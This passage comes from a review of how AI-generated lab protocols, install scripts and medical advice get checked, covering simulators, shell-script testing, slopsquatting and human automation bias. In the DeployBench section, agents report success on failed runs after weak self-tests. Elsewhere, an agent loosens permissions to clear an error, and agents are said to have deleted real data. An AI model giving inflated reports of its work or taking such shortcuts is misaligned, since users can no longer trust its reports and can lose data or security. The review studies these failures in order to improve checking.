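- Some quantities had no units.
- A step reused a vessel without washing it.
- An instruction to dry a solution over magnesium sulfate became a general drying operation, when the chemist was supposed to pass the solution through a cartridge of that powder.

Skreta and colleagues could add rules for units and dirty vessels, and they suggest a table of common boiling points. Other errors are harder to write rules for. One of their published examples, meant to show how well CLAIRify divides a complicated instruction into simple actions, contains a serious error that they don't mention. The original procedure cools one solution to 0°C and then adds a second drop by drop. The program chills the second solution's vessel while it is still empty, never cools the first solution, and combines the two without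 specifying slow addition. Chemists often use cooling and slow addition to keep a reaction from heating too quickly. The verifier accepted the program because each operation is valid on its own.

*BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) used a looser approach for biology. For each of 100 published protocols, GPT-4 defined its own operations and then rewrote the protocol as pseudocode, an informal kind of computer code. A program sent back code that was invalid or had numbers without units. A scientist checked every line and found that 59 protocols were correct, 24 needed changes to at most three lines, and 17 needed more.

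Missing units were still the most common fault, although a competent scientist could usually work them out. The more serious omissions were details of technique and the composition of materials such as buffers. An "Add buffer" operation compiles as long as "buffer" is on the materials list, even if nobody has specified what it contains.

A fixed vocabulary makes procedures easier to compare. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) defines one set of common actions for routine reactions, while BioPlanner treats "Mix" and "MixSubstance" as different operations.

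### Rules about the experiment

A checker can catch more errors if someone gives it rules about the experiment as well as the script's language. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives 22 such rules for a pipetting robot. One concerns the Bradford assay, a test that measures protein by a colour change. The robot will run a script that dispenses the comparison samples in either order, but the rule requires weakest to strongest because a trace of a strong sample left in the tip would spoil a weak one.

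Setty and colleagues planted one error in each of 13 scripts and added 11 scripts that they believed were correct. Two of those 11, both tutorials from the robot's manufacturer, reused a pipette tip when they shouldn't have. Five models checked all the scripts, and every model found all 13 planted errors, with or without the written rules. The rules mainly reduced false alarms. On the nine sound scripts, each model raised one to three false alarms with the rules and three to eight without them. A simple pattern-matching program that used the rules without a model missed five of the 15 faulty scripts.

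The perfect recall isn't very reassuring, because each planted error broke one of the 22 rules. A fault that no rule covers may go undetected, like a hazard missing from a HACCP plan.

### Simulated laboratories

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) first had robots carry out generated procedures in a simulated laboratory. The simulation reports collisions, missing plates and positions that a robot arm can't reach. Six models translated instructions for PCR, a routine method of copying DNA, into robot commands. All but GPT-5 omitted the commands to open the heating machine and the plate reader before putting a plate in.

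The error messages helped the models fix this mistake. Two needed a second attempt and three needed a third. Stronger models corrected every instance of the mistake after one message, while others fixed only the place where the simulated robot had stopped. One program passed the simulation even though it didn't peel the seal off the plate before measuring it. The simulation doesn't represent liquids or chemical reactions, so a researcher still had to read the procedure.

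In another trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed its own commands without the simulation. It identified that two plates would end up in the same place, revised the plan twice and marked it ready. The robot would still have pushed plates into closed machines.

GPT-5's perfect score in a separate test of written PCR plans is less impressive because Hsu and colleagues used one of GPT-5's own plans, which a biologist had approved, as the reference.

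#### Simulating the product

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that also works out what each step produces. Its 50 protocol tasks concern molecular cloning, the routine job of assembling a chosen piece of DNA into a small ring called a plasmid. A protocol passes if it runs and ends with a single product that has the right DNA sequence, whichever steps it uses.

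The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27.0% of the time, and the other seven passed between 4.0% and 19.0% of the time. The table shows what first stopped each of GPT-6 Astra's 500 attempts. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts.

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed | 135 |
| Unsuitable primers | 246 |
| Final tube didn't contain a single product | 92 |
| Protocol broke the rules of the language | 13 |
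| A laboratory step failed | 9 |
| Wrong DNA sequence | 5 |

Checking the language alone would have caught only 13 of the 365 failures, or less than 4%. Many of the others came from incompatible choices, such as two primers that were each suitable but wouldn't work as a pair. Sivakumar and colleagues report that a failed plan usually reads as complete and well reasoned, with much of the work correct. The simulator stops at the first fatal error, so the table can't show how many faults each plan had.

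A simulator can also select good protocols. GPT-6 Astra produced at least one passing protocol in ten attempts for 36 of the 50 tasks, so a laboratory that generated ten protocols per task and kept one that passed would have a candidate for 72% of the tasks. But the simulator would miss any error it can't represent. It may also reject some protocols that would work, and Sivakumar and colleagues didn't compare its results with real experiments.

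### Doing the experiment

Researchers who have carried out generated procedures report encouraging results, but mostly from a few runs. O'Donoghue and colleagues followed a GPT-4 protocol for growing *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and freezing it for storage, and the bacteria grew again after thawing. Hsu and colleagues used robots to run a generated PCR protocol. The test samples gave a strong signal, the controls didn't, and the readings were consistent with a scientist's readings from the same experiment done by hand. Choi and colleagues ran a Bradford assay from translated instructions. Skreta and colleagues had a robot arm mix red cabbage juice with vinegar and with baking soda, a classroom demonstration in which the juice turns pink or blue. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), all three robot runs of model-written scripts for a routine DNA assembly succeeded after the model fixed the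 errors that had stopped the scripts from compiling.

A procedure that succeeds in three runs out of three may still fail more often than it works. If it fails with probability f on each run, the chance of three successes in a row is (1 − f)³, which is still 5% when f is 63%.

A scientist had also reviewed the *E. coli* protocol beforehand, and the PCR protocol had passed both a simulation and a researcher's review. Their success is good evidence for the whole process, but it doesn't show how often an unchecked chatbot procedure would work.

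Chemists ran a larger test with MOSAIC, a collection of specialised models that write procedures for chemical synthesis. *Collective Intelligence of Specialized Language Models* reports that they used it to make more than 35 new compounds. Briefly's *collective intelligence for ai assisted chemical synthesis*, a summary of the published study, gives an overall success rate of 71%. A new reaction can fail even when the instructions are sensible, so the remaining 29% isn't the rate of wrong steps.

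#### When the procedure isn't at fault

An experiment can also fail because the robot didn't do what its commands specified. A pipette may leave half the liquid in the tip, and the cheap robots that Setty and colleagues studied have no sensor to detect this. The researchers added a camera and staged such failures. In recorded trials, their system caught 23 of 36 failures but also flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers as failures.

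In live trials with red dye, yellow dye and water, the robot dispensed too little five times with each liquid. With its default settings, the system caught three of the five failures with each dye and none with water. A more expensive setting, in which a vision model examined every transfer, caught all the dye failures but only one with water. A laboratory therefore has to check that the robot or person followed the written procedure before blaming it for a bad result.

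### Safety after a successful run

Like any execution check, a bench test covers only what someone measures. In the *E. coli* experiment, the aim was long-term storage, but the researchers thawed the bacteria an hour after finishing the protocol. They showed that the cells survived freezing but did not test whether the cells would survive a year in storage.

A bench test that measures only the final result may miss a dangerous step. Students learn to dilute concentrated sulfuric acid by adding it slowly to water, because pouring water into the acid can make the mixture boil and spit. Both orders can give the same concentration, so a test of the finished solution would pass the dangerous version. A robot behind a screen could also carry out that version without anyone getting hurt.

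Experienced people make generated procedures safer by filling in what the text leaves out. The scientist who reviewed BioPlanner's protocols judged them sufficient for "a competent lab scientist". Such a scientist would put on goggles or label a flask without being told to, but a beginner might not. In their cloning study, Sivakumar and colleagues warn that scientists with the least bench experience are the most likely to rely on a model's judgement and the least able to catch its errors.

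A small trial can be misleading too. A large batch has less surface for its volume than a small one and so loses heat more slowly. A mixture that stays cool in a test tube may overheat in a large flask, even if the student scales up every quantity correctly.

If a step is dangerous, the first bench test may cause an accident. Someone therefore has to look for hazards before that test, however well the procedure did in a simulator.

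## Install scripts and commands tested by running them

Testers can run a computer script on a disposable machine, whereas a first attempt at a laboratory procedure can hurt someone. They usually use a container, an isolated Linux system that starts in seconds and can be deleted afterwards. They can inspect every file the script changed and repeat the test as often as they like. Scripts are therefore easier to check than recipes or medication schedules, but testing still misses some of the worst faults.

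### A script with a missing underscore

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for a script to install version 2.1 of a note-taking program on a Linux computer that already has the program's archive. The script has five commands for Bash, which runs typed commands on most Linux systems.

1. `APP_DIR=notes`
2. `rm -rf "$HOME/$APPDIR"/*`
3. `mkdir -p "$HOME/$APP_DIR"`
4. `tar -xzf /tmp/notes-2.1.tar.gz -C "$HOME/$APP_DIR"`
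5. `echo "Installed"`

Line 1 stores the folder name `notes` in the variable `APP_DIR`. Line 2 should delete any older version from that folder, line 3 creates the folder if necessary, line 4 unpacks the program into it, and line 5 prints a message.

But line 2 has `APPDIR`, without the underscore. That variable has no value, so Bash replaces it with nothing, and the path leads to Ana's home folder. The command deletes everything there except hidden files, including all the documents and photos. The remaining lines work normally, so Ana still gets the message "Installed" and a working program.

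| Check | What it does | Result for this script |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check (`bash -n`) | Reads the script for broken grammar | Passes |
| ShellCheck | Looks for suspicious code | Warns of a possible misspelling |
| Dry run | Prints the commands without carrying them out | Shows the wrong path to anyone who reads it |
| Run in a clean container | Carries out the script on a fresh system | Passes |
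| Test of the final state | Checks that the program is there and starts | Passes |
| Second run | Checks that repeating the script is safe | Passes |

The three checks that involve running the script all miss the fault.

### Checks before running

The syntax check would catch a missing quotation mark but not the misspelled `APPDIR`, which is a valid variable name. ShellCheck, a free program for static analysis (examining code without running it), catches the misspelling because `APPDIR` has no value and the very similar `APP_DIR` does. It would not flag `APP_DIR=Documents` on line 1, even though a correctly spelled line 2 would then delete Ana's documents. It also would not flag an archive of version 1.2.

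*BashCoder-R1* (Xu, 2026) used ShellCheck to train a model to write Bash scripts. The model was rewarded for correct syntax, robustness as measured by ShellCheck, and reasoning in the required format. This should discourage mistakes like the missing underscore, but a model can't learn from ShellCheck which version of a program the user needs.

Static checks can also raise many false alarms. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The checker looks at the syntax, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. If 1 command in 100 were invalid, only about 9% of its warnings would be right. The options check caused all the false alarms, because help texts are incomplete. The other two checks caught half of the errors with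 no false alarms, so they are worth running every time. Ana's script would pass all three checks, since every command in it is valid.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes a stricter approach, a verifier that tries to prove that server-configuration code meets the user's request. The paper reports that 79.8% of the programs the verifier accepted were correct. Some of the incorrect ones copied a file from the wrong computer. The verifier accepted them because the target file would exist either way, and would have the right contents if the source files on the two computers happened to match.

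Asking a model to read the code may not catch its errors. *MintEval* (2026) tested programs for trading strategies, some of which ran without an error but didn't follow the strategy the user had asked for. The model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, approved every program it read, including 55 of these faulty programs by Claude Opus 5.5 and 120 by GPT-5.4-mini. Running the programs and comparing their behaviour with that of a correct version exposed the failures. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a newer judge might have caught some of them.

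A dry run shows what a command would do. Some programs have an option for this, but `rm`, which deletes files, doesn't. Ana can put `echo` in front of it to make Bash print the full command instead of running it. On Ana's own computer, this would list everything in the home folder, which would be hard to miss. A dry run is less useful when later commands depend on earlier ones. If line 2 deletes files that line 1 downloads, a dry run of both lines can't list those files because they haven't been downloaded yet.

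### What a clean container hides

Running an install script in a clean container is a good way to expose missing steps. On a programmer's computer, the script may work only because someone installed a necessary package months ago. *BootstrapAgent* (2026), a system that writes set-up instructions, avoids this problem by testing them in a container with only basic tools.

In Ana's case, testing in a clean container doesn't reveal the fault. A new container's home folder normally has only a few hidden settings files, so line 2 has nothing to delete. Testing the final state doesn't reveal the fault either. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes a typical set of checks, which look for the necessary files, folders and settings and then run a few commands to see whether the software works. Ana's program would pass these checks because nothing it needs is missing.

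The second run tests whether the script is idempotent, meaning that repeating it leaves the same result. This would catch a script that adds a duplicate line to a settings file each time. But when Ana's script runs again, it deletes the `notes` folder and reinstalls the program, leaving the same result as a correct script would.

To catch the fault, the tester has to put ordinary files in the home folder before the run and check that they are still there afterwards. More generally, the tester can list all the files before and after the run and investigate any change outside the `notes` folder. Most final-state tests miss data loss because they check only what the script should change.

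A test run can also miss security problems. A script can let every user of the computer alter a settings file, or start a database that accepts connections from the whole network, and the program will still work without errors. To find these problems, the tester would have to inspect the file permissions and the open ports (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections). A port that can't be reached from outside the container may still be exposed on a real server.

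### Exit codes

When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is zero if the command reported no error and nonzero if it failed. By default, Bash keeps running a script after a command fails, and the script's exit code is that of its last command. If Ana's archive is missing, line 4 fails, but line 5 still prints "Installed" and returns zero, so a program that checks only the script's exit code would record a success.

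Adding `set -e` at the top of a script makes Bash stop at the first command that fails. This matters most when a later command is safe only if an earlier one worked. Suppose a script goes to the folder `old-notes` and then deletes everything in the current folder. If `old-notes` doesn't exist, the first command fails, and without `set -e` the second command deletes everything in the folder the script started from.

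`set -e` wouldn't save Ana's files, though, because `rm` deletes them successfully and returns zero. `set -u` makes Bash stop when it reaches an unset variable, so it would stop the script at line 2, before any damage. The script would also stop there in the clean container, so the test run would reveal the fault.

A script that stops early may leave a half-finished installation, and `set -e` doesn't stop the script on every failure. For example, when one command passes its output to another, Bash checks only the last command's exit code unless the script also has `set -o pipefail`.

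Experiments confirm that an exit code of zero is weak evidence that a setup script worked. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing setup scripts for 329 Python projects and 665 Java and Kotlin projects, excluding those that a fixed script could handle. A Python project counted as correctly set up if a static check found no missing packages. The best system, an agent based on GPT-4o, wrote scripts that finished with exit code zero for 310 Python projects, but only 22 of those projects were correctly set up.

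The measure is harsh because some projects contain obsolete code that refers to packages that can't be installed. Scripts by professional programmers passed for only 20 of 30 projects, but the best automatic result on the same 30 was only three.

### How well agents set up software

Several newer benchmarks run the installed software. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave the coding agent OpenHands 93 tasks on a bare Linux system, such as installing a project's packages or starting a database. Each task has a fixed command that tests whether the result works. OpenHands succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the project set-ups, depending on the model it used. One of its recurring faults was making changes that didn't persist, so a person who took over later would find them gone.

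*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on the 54 project set-ups. The system divides an installation into blocks, such as system packages, the programming language and the project's own packages. It runs and tests each block, then saves a copy of the container. If a block fails, the system tries to repair it. If an earlier block caused the failure, the system restores the copy saved before that earlier block. At the end, it reruns the whole script in a new container.

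With GPT-5.4, HerAgent succeeded on 90.7% of the 54 projects, but a project counted as a success if any of three attempts worked. Individual attempts succeeded 73% of the time, which is closer to what someone would get from running the system once. All three attempts worked for only 25 projects.

In DataHub, one of the projects, an agent installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. The installation succeeded, so that check didn't catch the wrong version. The failure appeared seven commands later, because the project's web interface relied on an old hashing method that version 17 no longer supported. An agent that repaired only the last command would have missed the cause.

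*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark in which agents had to install the software behind 51 research tasks on a new cloud computer. A hidden test then ran a small version of an experiment from each paper. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47.1%, and the other three models solved between 7.8% and 27.5%. Newer models would probably do better.

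Of the 181 failed runs, 99 showed none of the usual signs of trouble, such as a crash or a missing package, and failed only the test written for that experiment. The agents also judged their own work poorly. GPT-5.3-Codex reported success in 12 of its 25 failed runs. Even if it also reported success in all 26 runs that worked, nearly a third of its success reports were wrong.

In one of those 12 runs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a test that tried the paper's method on a toy example. The test passed, but the real experiment needed a package that the agent had never installed. Wang and colleagues found that every failed run that GPT-5.3-Codex ended itself had included a meaningful test, but the test was too weak or checked the wrong thing. An agent's report that it has tested a script is therefore worth little unless the user knows what the test was.

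Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, including security, science and machine learning. According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on version 4.0 with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. On the older version 2.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the best score listed on its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, at 91.4%.

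Terminal-Bench reports that the best score on version 3.0 at its launch was about 34%. The rise to 67% isn't all due to better models, because Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, fixed 19 others and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task for version 4.0.

Running code removes the need for a reference procedure, but somebody still has to write a correct test, and tests can be faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, such as tests that were too loose or software that had changed since the release. Fixing the defects raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points, although the ranking hardly changed.

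### Package names that models invent

Most install scripts download packages (ready-made pieces of software) from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model can write `pip install` followed by a plausible name for a package that has never existed.

An install command that names an unregistered package stops with an error and does no damage. But anyone can publish a package, so an attacker who guesses which nonexistent names models generate can register one and fill it with malicious code. The same command then installs the attacker's software and returns exit code zero. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

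Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only |
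|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer much worse than the others. But the best result is about the same as the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues found for GPT-4 Turbo, so the best models had barely improved in two years. The five models did not search the web, and an agent that looks up each package should invent fewer names.

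Earlier versions of Churilov's study put the rates about a fifth too high, partly because they counted some real packages as invented. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For instance, programmers install `pillow`, but their code refers to it as `PIL`.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. Asking a second model about these is unlikely to help, and an attacker who registered one could reach users of several chatbots at once. Attackers don't seem to be registering invented names on a large scale yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) appeared in a registry within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

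Checking that a package exists before installing it catches only invented names that nobody has registered, which are harmless. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) examined code from models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names they flagged as invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. They added a classifier that judges a package by its name and its registry entry. A user can do something similar by copying the install command from the project's official website.

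### What error messages repair

An agent can run each command in a script, read any error message and try again, whereas a chatbot that only writes the script gets no feedback on whether it works. Eliseeva and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-4o.

| | Script written in one go | Agent with a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Python: script finished with exit code zero | 47.4% | 94.2% |
| Python: project correctly set up | 5.5% | 6.7% |
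| Java and Kotlin: script finished with exit code zero | 18.8% | 82.3% |
| Java and Kotlin: project correctly set up | 8.6% | 29.5% |

For Python, feedback nearly doubled the share of scripts that finished cleanly but hardly changed the share that worked. This is partly because the researchers built the agent's script from commands that had returned zero, so they could expect it to finish cleanly. It is probably also because a missing Python package causes no error until a program tries to use it. Java and Kotlin projects have to be compiled, which reveals many missing parts at once, and the agent did more than three times as well on them.

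Other systems have gained more. Li and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which success rose from 10.5% to 28.8%, from 10.0% to 66.0% and from 22.1% to 86.0% when the system could correct itself. The versions that could correct themselves also had other advantages, such as extra attempts, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

How an agent responds to an error seems to matter too. In DeployBench, agents read the logs or changed the command after 53% of failed commands in successful runs, compared with 36% in failed runs, where they more often waited or tried the same thing again. Harder tasks could explain some of this difference, since an agent that has run out of ideas can do little but repeat itself.

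An agent can fix a problem in its own container but leave the fix out of the script, so the user never gets it. Li and colleagues tested a version of HerAgent that never wrote its repairs back to the script. It passed its own checks on 66.7% of the projects, but only 25.9% passed the benchmark's test when they ran the scripts from scratch. The finished script should therefore be run once more in a new container.

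Omissions are the biggest problem here, as they were in hospitals and laboratories. Li and colleagues classified 904 failures. Missing or unavailable packages and other components the project needed caused 46% of them, and missing system tools caused another 6%. Conflicts between packages caused 17.5%, and outright mistakes in the generated scripts, such as wrong paths, caused 12.5%.

An agent can also remove an error message in a way that makes things worse. If a program can't write to a folder, the agent may give every user permission to write there. The error disappears and the test passes, but the computer is now less secure.

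#### Damage that comes before the feedback

Feedback from running Ana's script comes too late to help. The deletion produces no error message, so the mistake in line 2 goes unnoticed until someone finds that files are missing. Similarly, a malicious package can run its code during installation, before the agent has any output to examine.

Saved copies help if the agent works in a container. HerAgent restored an earlier copy in 20 runs across four benchmarks, and 14 of those runs succeeded. But restoring a container doesn't bring back a deleted cloud database or recall a sent email. An agent that works directly on someone's computer may have no copy to restore. In reported incidents, agents have deleted real data.

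Commands that delete, overwrite or send something need a check before they run, even if you can test the rest of the script by running it. For Ana, ShellCheck or `set -u` would have been enough. If line 1 had named the wrong folder, neither would have helped, and she would have needed a dry run or a backup.

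## Whether people catch the wrong step

Someone has to spot a bad delete command, a wrong dose or weak vinegar before it does harm, so most safety advice ends with "have a person check it". In experiments on such checking, most of them with medicines, people caught between 9% and 100% of the errors, depending on the kind of error and how they checked.

### Pharmacists with and without a model

For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues wrote 40 fictional hospital cases from 16 specialties, with 91 prescribing errors adapted from their own hospital's records. Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a different seven or eight with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with at least a day between the two sets. To get credit for an error, they had to identify the drug and the problem, and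 propose a suitable fix that didn't put the patient at risk.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 91 errors | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| The 29 errors that could do serious harm | About 44% | 52% | 66% |

On the serious errors, the pharmacists did 1.5 times as well with the model as without it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the overall differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.38) and a gap of 22 points on 29 errors is about six errors. With the model, the pharmacists still missed or mishandled a third of the serious errors, and 43% of the problems they reported weren't on the expert panel's list.

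If the pharmacists and the model had missed errors independently, and the pharmacists had accepted every correct suggestion, together they would have caught about 74% of the errors (1 − 0.54 × 0.49). They caught 61%, so they tended to miss the same errors or the pharmacists rejected some correct suggestions.

The model's help seems to have made pharmacists less accurate on wrong dosage regimens. Pharmacists were 52% accurate alone and 43% accurate with the model. Ong and colleagues note that the model's training wasn't restricted to curated or up-to-date dosing guidelines, and that wrong AI predictions have also misled radiologists. This result is the least reassuring for anyone checking a procedure, because a wrong dose is a typical single-step error.

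The cases also differed from ordinary work in two ways that probably made the task easier than reading a long run of mostly correct prescriptions. They averaged more than two errors each, and the errors came from pharmacists' reports, so they were of kinds that pharmacists do catch.

### Two nurses instead of one

Hospitals have long had a second person check risky medicines. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US medication safety organisation ISMP, collects detection rates from several studies. Two pharmacy studies found that a second check caught 95% of errors. At that detection rate, a second check would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%.

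Results at the bedside are less impressive. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), nurses treated a simulated patient either alone or with a second nurse checking. Nurses working alone caught 54% of wrong vials and 9% of errors in doses based on the patient's weight. With a double check, they caught every wrong vial but only 33% of the dosing errors. A check that catches 33% of errors would only reduce a 10% error rate to 6.7%.

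The nurses in Levin and colleagues' study averaged 93% when they had to calculate doses themselves. The two groups and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the difficulty may be less in doing the arithmetic than in thinking to do it when someone has already supplied an answer.

ISMP says the two people who are checking must work separately, without knowing each other's results. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says it contains five units of insulin, the colleague already knows what to expect. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three quarters preferred to check together.

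Health System Sustainability, an Australian research partnership, describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give children 5,140 doses. The nurses almost always did the double checks that hospital policy required, but rarely did them independently. When one nurse had already told the other what to expect, the double check prevented no more errors than a single check. Each double check took over six minutes.

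Independent checks catch more errors, at least when the staff are experienced. In a simulation at two children's hospitals, 82 nurses caught 66% of planted errors when checking alone and 78% when two of them checked independently. Nurses with at least five years' experience improved from 63% to 83%. Newer nurses didn't improve, and they caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, perhaps because they relied on the colleague who would check next.

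*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say whether double checking works, which is unsurprising given that the term covers such different practices. Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.

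Even a careful, independent check can miss an error with an outside cause, such as a confusing label, because the same cause can mislead both people. ISMP distinguishes these errors from random slips, which a second person is unlikely to repeat. A shared gap in knowledge can similarly mislead two models.

### When the advice comes from a model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) used a task similar to reviewing a written procedure. Twenty primary care physicians read AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the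 errors, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Only one physician sent no errors, Medical Economics reports. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

People trained to use AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group chose the right diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both received sound advice, the first group's accuracy on the other three was about 62%.

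In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image. Half of them got a plain AI verdict in some trials, and the other half also saw how certain the AI was. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

| Pills | AI advice | No AI | Plain verdict | Verdict with certainty |
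|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject (correct) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (incorrect) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept (correct) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (incorrect) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Correct advice from the AI helped the pharmacists catch wrong pills, and false alarms led them to reject right ones. The researchers conclude that showing the AI's certainty protected the pharmacists when the AI approved the wrong pills. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, for a total of 30 decisions per group, so the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions.

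The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, as did people with a favourable view of AI. Reviewers would probably leave more errors uncorrected if they could approve a step with one click but had to fill in a long form to object.

People don't always defer to AI, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reader who distrusts the tool may also miss an error, by ignoring a correct warning about the vinegar.

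Some evidence also suggests that experts resist bad advice better in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Human review can work very well in the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Unlike someone reading a new recipe, a clinician who was in the room knows what the note should contain.

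### Why readers miss errors

One explanation for missed errors comes from Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). Checking takes effort, and a reader who has seen many correct outputs has reason to spend that effort elsewhere.

If that is right, the experiments may overstate how well people catch errors. The researchers raised the error rate of the pharmacists' AI from 1.5% to 21% to collect enough errors. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, and the researchers in the Pakistan trial put them in half the recommendations. None of these experiments shows whether a reader would catch an error after fifty correct recipes in a row.

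A short run of good advice may be enough to build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 80% and 20%.

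Coherent text can also make readers less suspicious, as it did for the annotators who missed obvious failures in Chang and colleagues' early trials. Omissions are especially hard to catch because, as *For the record* points out, the reader has to notice what is missing.

A reader who has seen the model's answer is no longer an independent checker. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with the help of AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Even physicians did this, and the effect was particularly strong when the answer came with a written explanation.

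### Experts and lay readers

In the same study, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. The lead author, Orson Xu, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

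If the two percentages are on the same scale, explanations help lay people on average whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21/34). Current models are probably right more often than that on ordinary recipes. But explanations can help on average and still increase the harm from the rare dangerous step, because they mislead people when the AI is wrong.

Reading more carefully won't help someone who doesn't know the 5% rule, and people may not notice when they have been misled. Of the 185 medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so students' ratings of its influence didn't show whether its advice was good.

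### Ways to present a procedure for review

Since people overlook errors in smooth text, a different layout might help. Researchers have tested some layouts, but mostly not on procedures.

| Layout | What the checker sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | The full procedure, as the model wrote it | Tested on patient messages and worked maths |
| One step at a time | A single step, with buttons to move on or back | Tested on worked maths |
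| Risky values only | Each critical value beside a trusted source | Proposed, with indirect evidence from checklists |
| Blind recalculation | The inputs but not the model's answer | Tested in medication checks between people |

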